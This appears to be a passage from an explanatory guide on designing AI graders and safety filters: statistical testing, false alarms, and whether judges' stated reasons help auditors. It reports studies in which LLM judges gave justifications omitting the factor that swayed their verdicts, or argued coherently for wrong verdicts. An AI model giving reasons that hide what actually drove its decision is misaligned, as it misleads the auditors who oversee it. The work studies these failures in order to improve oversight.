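*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) switches to an exact version of McNemar's test when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. The exact version calculates the probability of the split directly. Five disagreements can never show a significant difference, because even a five-to-zero split has a p-value of 0.06. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared model and human judges on at most eight clips at a time. Of seven differences that had looked significant, only two remained significant under the exact test.

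Four arms also form six pairs, and a developer who tests all six is more likely to find a difference that isn't real. *LLMAdBench* (2026) corrects for multiple comparisons with the Holm procedure, which requires the smallest of six p-values to be below 0.05 / 6, or about 0.008. The result above would miss that threshold, but it would count as significant if the developer had chosen that comparison as the main one before running the test.

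A test that finds no significant difference in accuracy with and without explanations may have been too small to detect one, so it doesn't establish that the grader can do without them. Before the test, the developer should decide how large a loss of accuracy is acceptable, say one percentage point, and drop the explanations only if the confidence interval excludes a larger loss.

### False alarms and misses at the threshold in use

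A filter also needs to be tested at its intended operating point. If it wrongly flags 3 of 300 safe items, its measured false-alarm rate is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. For a service that receives 99,000 safe prompts, that range corresponds to about 200 to 2,900 false alarms. Thirty errors on 3,000 safe items would narrow the interval to between 0.7% and 1.4%.

The developer can avoid most of the expense of labelling thousands of harmless prompts by running all four arms on ordinary traffic and having people label only the prompts that at least one arm flags. This finds every false alarm but not the unsafe prompts that all four arms let through, so measuring misses still requires a separate set of known unsafe prompts.

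Each arm also needs its own threshold, because reasoning changes the distribution of scores. A comparison at the default threshold can favor the worse arm, as it did for Chegini and colleagues' trained filter. The developer should set the thresholds on one part of the data and count errors on another. Otherwise, the thresholds will partly overfit the test items.

Accuracy can also stay almost the same while the errors change. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 14 judges decided whether answers to questions about images were correct. Some answers came with a supporting explanation, whether or not the answer was correct.

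| Average over 14 judges | No explanation | Plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% |

When the judges saw explanations, accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7% depending on the type of explanation. The judges became more likely to accept any answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Gemma 3-27B's accuracy rose even though it rejected fewer wrong answers. Two of the newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, so this effect also needs testing on the specific grader being used.

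The developer should therefore run McNemar's test separately on safe and unsafe items. It also helps to look separately at the kinds of item that matter most. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 89.7% of a set of hard comparisons, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 80.5%. But where the worse answer left out an important qualification, Sonnet was right 59.2% of the time and Haiku about 70.5%.

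### What people can do with a reason

The best argument for keeping explanations, even when they lower accuracy, is that people need them to audit, contest and repair verdicts. If a filter blocks the server question and returns only "unsafe", the user can't tell what to change and the developer can't tell what went wrong. Adding even a bad reason, such as "it asks about killing", would reveal the filter's mistake, so the user could reword the question and the developer could look for other harmless uses of the word.

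An explanation can be true but still mislead the person who relies on it, because it leaves something out. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets are above the limit and it owns a suitable home, and either fact alone makes it ineligible. A model's explanation mentions only the assets. The family could reduce them, apply again and be refused because of the home.

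Arunkumar V tested explanations from 20 models on seven sets of rules, covering benefits and access to computer systems. In six of the seven, when several independent reasons applied, an explanation that cited only one almost never gave the applicant a way to change the outcome. Judges who were asked whether the stated reasons were correct gave high ratings to 84% to 89% of explanations, and these ratings barely separated useful explanations from the rest (ROC-AUC 0.56 to 0.62). When GPT-6 Luna was asked whether acting on the explanation would work, its ratings reached a ROC-AUC of 0.97.

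Instructing the model to list every rule that applied raised the share of explanations that could lead to a different decision by 14 to 61 percentage points in all 14 open models that had room to improve. This measure is optimistic because it counts an explanation as useful if any change to the facts it cites would change the decision. When three small models gave specific advice, following it exactly succeeded for only 17% to 21% of explanations.

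In these tests, a program applied the rules and the language models only explained its decisions, so the explanations couldn't affect the decisions. An institution can give people reasons without having its grader reason first.

Auditors may also do better with evidence than with a complete argument. In Jain, Bridgers and colleagues' *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind study, crowdworkers checked whether AI-written sentences were accurate. On the 280 sentences an AI fact-checker was least certain about, the workers were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time with its search results and quoted evidence. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did not do significantly better than without help. The reasoning and verdict made them more accurate when the fact-checker was right but less accurate when it was wrong.

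The benefit also depended on the workers' experience. In a later round, when they had become more accurate on their own, the evidence no longer helped significantly, and the fullest version, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy.

Readers may also find an explanation useful without learning much from it. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) summarised a judge's general behaviour as a short set of rules, so that auditors would not have to read a reason for every item. Users found the rules significantly more useful than those from an earlier method, but their understanding of the judge improved only marginally.

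Checking rationales also costs money. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) estimates that checking one rationale costs about $0.60 with three people and $0.017 with a model. For 10,000 verdicts, that comes to $6,000 with people or $170 with a model. Most auditors will therefore read a sample or rely on another model, whose judgments may also be swayed by plausible text.

### Plausible reasons for wrong verdicts

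An auditor who checks only whether the reason supports the verdict will miss most mistakes. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected 2,205 pairs of model responses in seven languages. For each pair, a person chose the better response, or a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice. Twelve judges did the same.

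People then read 390 of the judges' rationales without seeing the responses and tried to identify the verdict each supported. When the judge had disagreed with the human label, readers identified the judge's verdict from 87% of the rationales and the human one from 2%, so the rationales mostly argued coherently for the wrong verdict.

Mikhailov and colleagues measured how much of the human reasoning each AI judge's rationale covered, using a program that estimates whether one text implies another. Claude Sonnet 4 covered the most, at 39%, and the lowest-scoring judge covered 23%. Coverage was 36% to 39% when the judge agreed with the human verdict and 21% to 23% when it didn't.

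Two people can prefer the same response for different good reasons, so the low scores don't mean that most of the judges' reasons were bad. Only one person labelled each pair, so the data can't show how well human reasons would cover one another. Mikhailov and colleagues also didn't check the coverage measure against human ratings. The difference in scores between right and wrong verdicts is more informative than the scores themselves.

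A model can reach a correct verdict but give a poor reason for it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged Li and colleagues' hard comparisons correctly, its rationale identified the relevant error or criterion 83.3% of the time, compared with 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A developer who wants explanations for auditors should therefore score the rationales separately from the verdicts.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

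To repair a grader, a developer needs to know what caused its verdict, and the rationale may not mention the cause. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached false labels to pairs of responses, such as a date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other, and then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first response 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date. None of its justifications mentioned the date.

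On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and its justifications again never mentioned the date. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its justifications on factual questions, but its choices still shifted by 32 points. These are older models. They were also asked to give the choice before the reason, so the reasons couldn't have caused the choices. Still, the results show that a reason written after a verdict can omit the factor that most influenced that verdict.

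Reasoning that comes before a verdict can affect it, but readers can't easily tell which parts did. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how each reasoning step affected the answers of small Qwen models solving mathematics problems. After each step, they had the model continue 50 times and recorded the share of continuations that reached its original answer. They considered a step important if it clearly changed that share by more than ten percentage points.

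In one solution, the model wrote two similar remarks about checking for an error. The first made no difference, but the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the share from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues then had judges of up to 32 billion parameters pick out the important steps from the text. The best judge scored only one ninth to one sixth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task reached about half of that maximum when the final answer was wrong, but only 10% to 20% when it was right.

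Du and colleagues acknowledge that a logically necessary step has no measured effect if the model would nearly always reach the right answer anyway. Larger judges might also do better. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume that the most convincing sentence in a rationale decided the verdict.

Reasoning can matter even less when the prompt supplies an answer. On 100 moral questions, 58% of a small model's responses contained at least one important step, but only 15% did when the prompt also gave an "expert" opinion. The model still wrote out its reasoning, but it had usually settled on the expert's answer from the start. A grader may do the same when its prompt includes an earlier verdict.

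Tapwal and colleagues tried to tie verdicts more closely to evidence. In their method, a judge writes notes with quotations for each criterion, then scores the summaries using only those notes, which it can no longer change. They tested five small open models, which compared paraphrases of the same summary under false labels and then received the true labels. With ordinary prompts, the models changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after the correction, and reasoning through a list of criteria helped very little. With locked notes, they changed 5% to 22%.

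Some of this stability probably comes from the judges declaring more ties, since a label has less to reverse when the verdict is a tie. Tapwal and colleagues also tested summaries padded with redundant text. Padding shifted 4% to 11% of the ordinary judges' verdicts towards the longer summary, compared with 9% to 14% with criteria-based reasoning and at most 2% with locked notes. They give no confidence intervals, but the method is easy to add to the four-arm test.

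A developer can also test a stated reason by changing the item. If the reason is "it asks about killing", the developer can replace "kill" with "stop" and run the grader again. If the verdict is still "unsafe", the word wasn't necessary for it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a related test, in which a reader predicts a model's answer to a follow-up question with and without seeing the model's explanation of its first answer. An explanation that doesn't improve these predictions would be little help in repairing the grader.

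### Four designs for an overseer

The designs differ in cost as well as in accuracy and what they offer an auditor. Laddha and colleagues calculate cost as

cost = N × (α × B_in + β × B)

where N is the number of items, B_in and B are the numbers of input and output tokens, and α and β are their prices. The table assumes a 1,000-token prompt and output tokens that cost five times as much as input tokens. A verdict takes 5 tokens, a short reason 60 and full reasoning 1,000.

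| Design | Accuracy | Relative cost | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | Good with clear criteria or a strict threshold | 1 | Can count errors, but not see reasons |
| Verdict, then reason | Same as verdict alone for an untrained judge | 1.3 | Readable, but may omit the real cause |
| Reason, then verdict | Best when the verdict needs checkable steps | 5.9 | Can affect the verdict, but important steps are hard to identify |
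| Separate verdicts on five criteria | Depends on the criteria and format | 5 | Shows which criterion failed |

**Verdict alone.** Asking only for a verdict may leave some of the model's information unused. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) trained simple classifiers to read preferences from the internal activations of 50 judges. On LLMBar, a test of judging how well responses follow instructions, average accuracy was 48% for the judges' stated verdicts and 85% for the classifiers. The gap was much smaller on JudgeBench, at 52% versus 55%. The method needs access to the model's internals and doesn't give an auditor a readable reason.

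Training a grader to give its verdict before its reason sometimes improves the verdicts. The developer can also save money by generating reasons only for flagged items. If the grader flags 1.4% of prompts, the reasons add about 0.4% to the cost, and every blocked user can still receive an explanation.

PRIMEAPE shows how much the result of asking for a reason before the verdict can depend on the rest of the format. The table gives the average change in macro-F1 compared with judging all five criteria in one call without rationales.

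| Format | No rationale | Rationale before each verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria in one call | 0 | +1.4 |
| One call per criterion | −0.2 | about −1.7 |

The gain of 1.4 points came from three weak judges, which improved by an average of 7 points, partly because they gave more verdicts in a readable form. The other nine judges must have lost about half a point on average. Mikhailov and colleagues ran each judge only once per item, so small differences for individual judges may be due to chance.

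**Separate verdicts per criterion.** Adding rationales to separate calls lowered the average in all seven languages, most of all for judgements of truthfulness. The rationales were also about twice as long as in a single call (65 tokens against 33), and less of their content followed from the human reasons. Separate calls still prevent interference between criteria, and an auditor can see which criterion an answer failed without any free text. If a fixed rule then combines the verdicts, the developer can trace a mistake to a particular criterion or to the rule.
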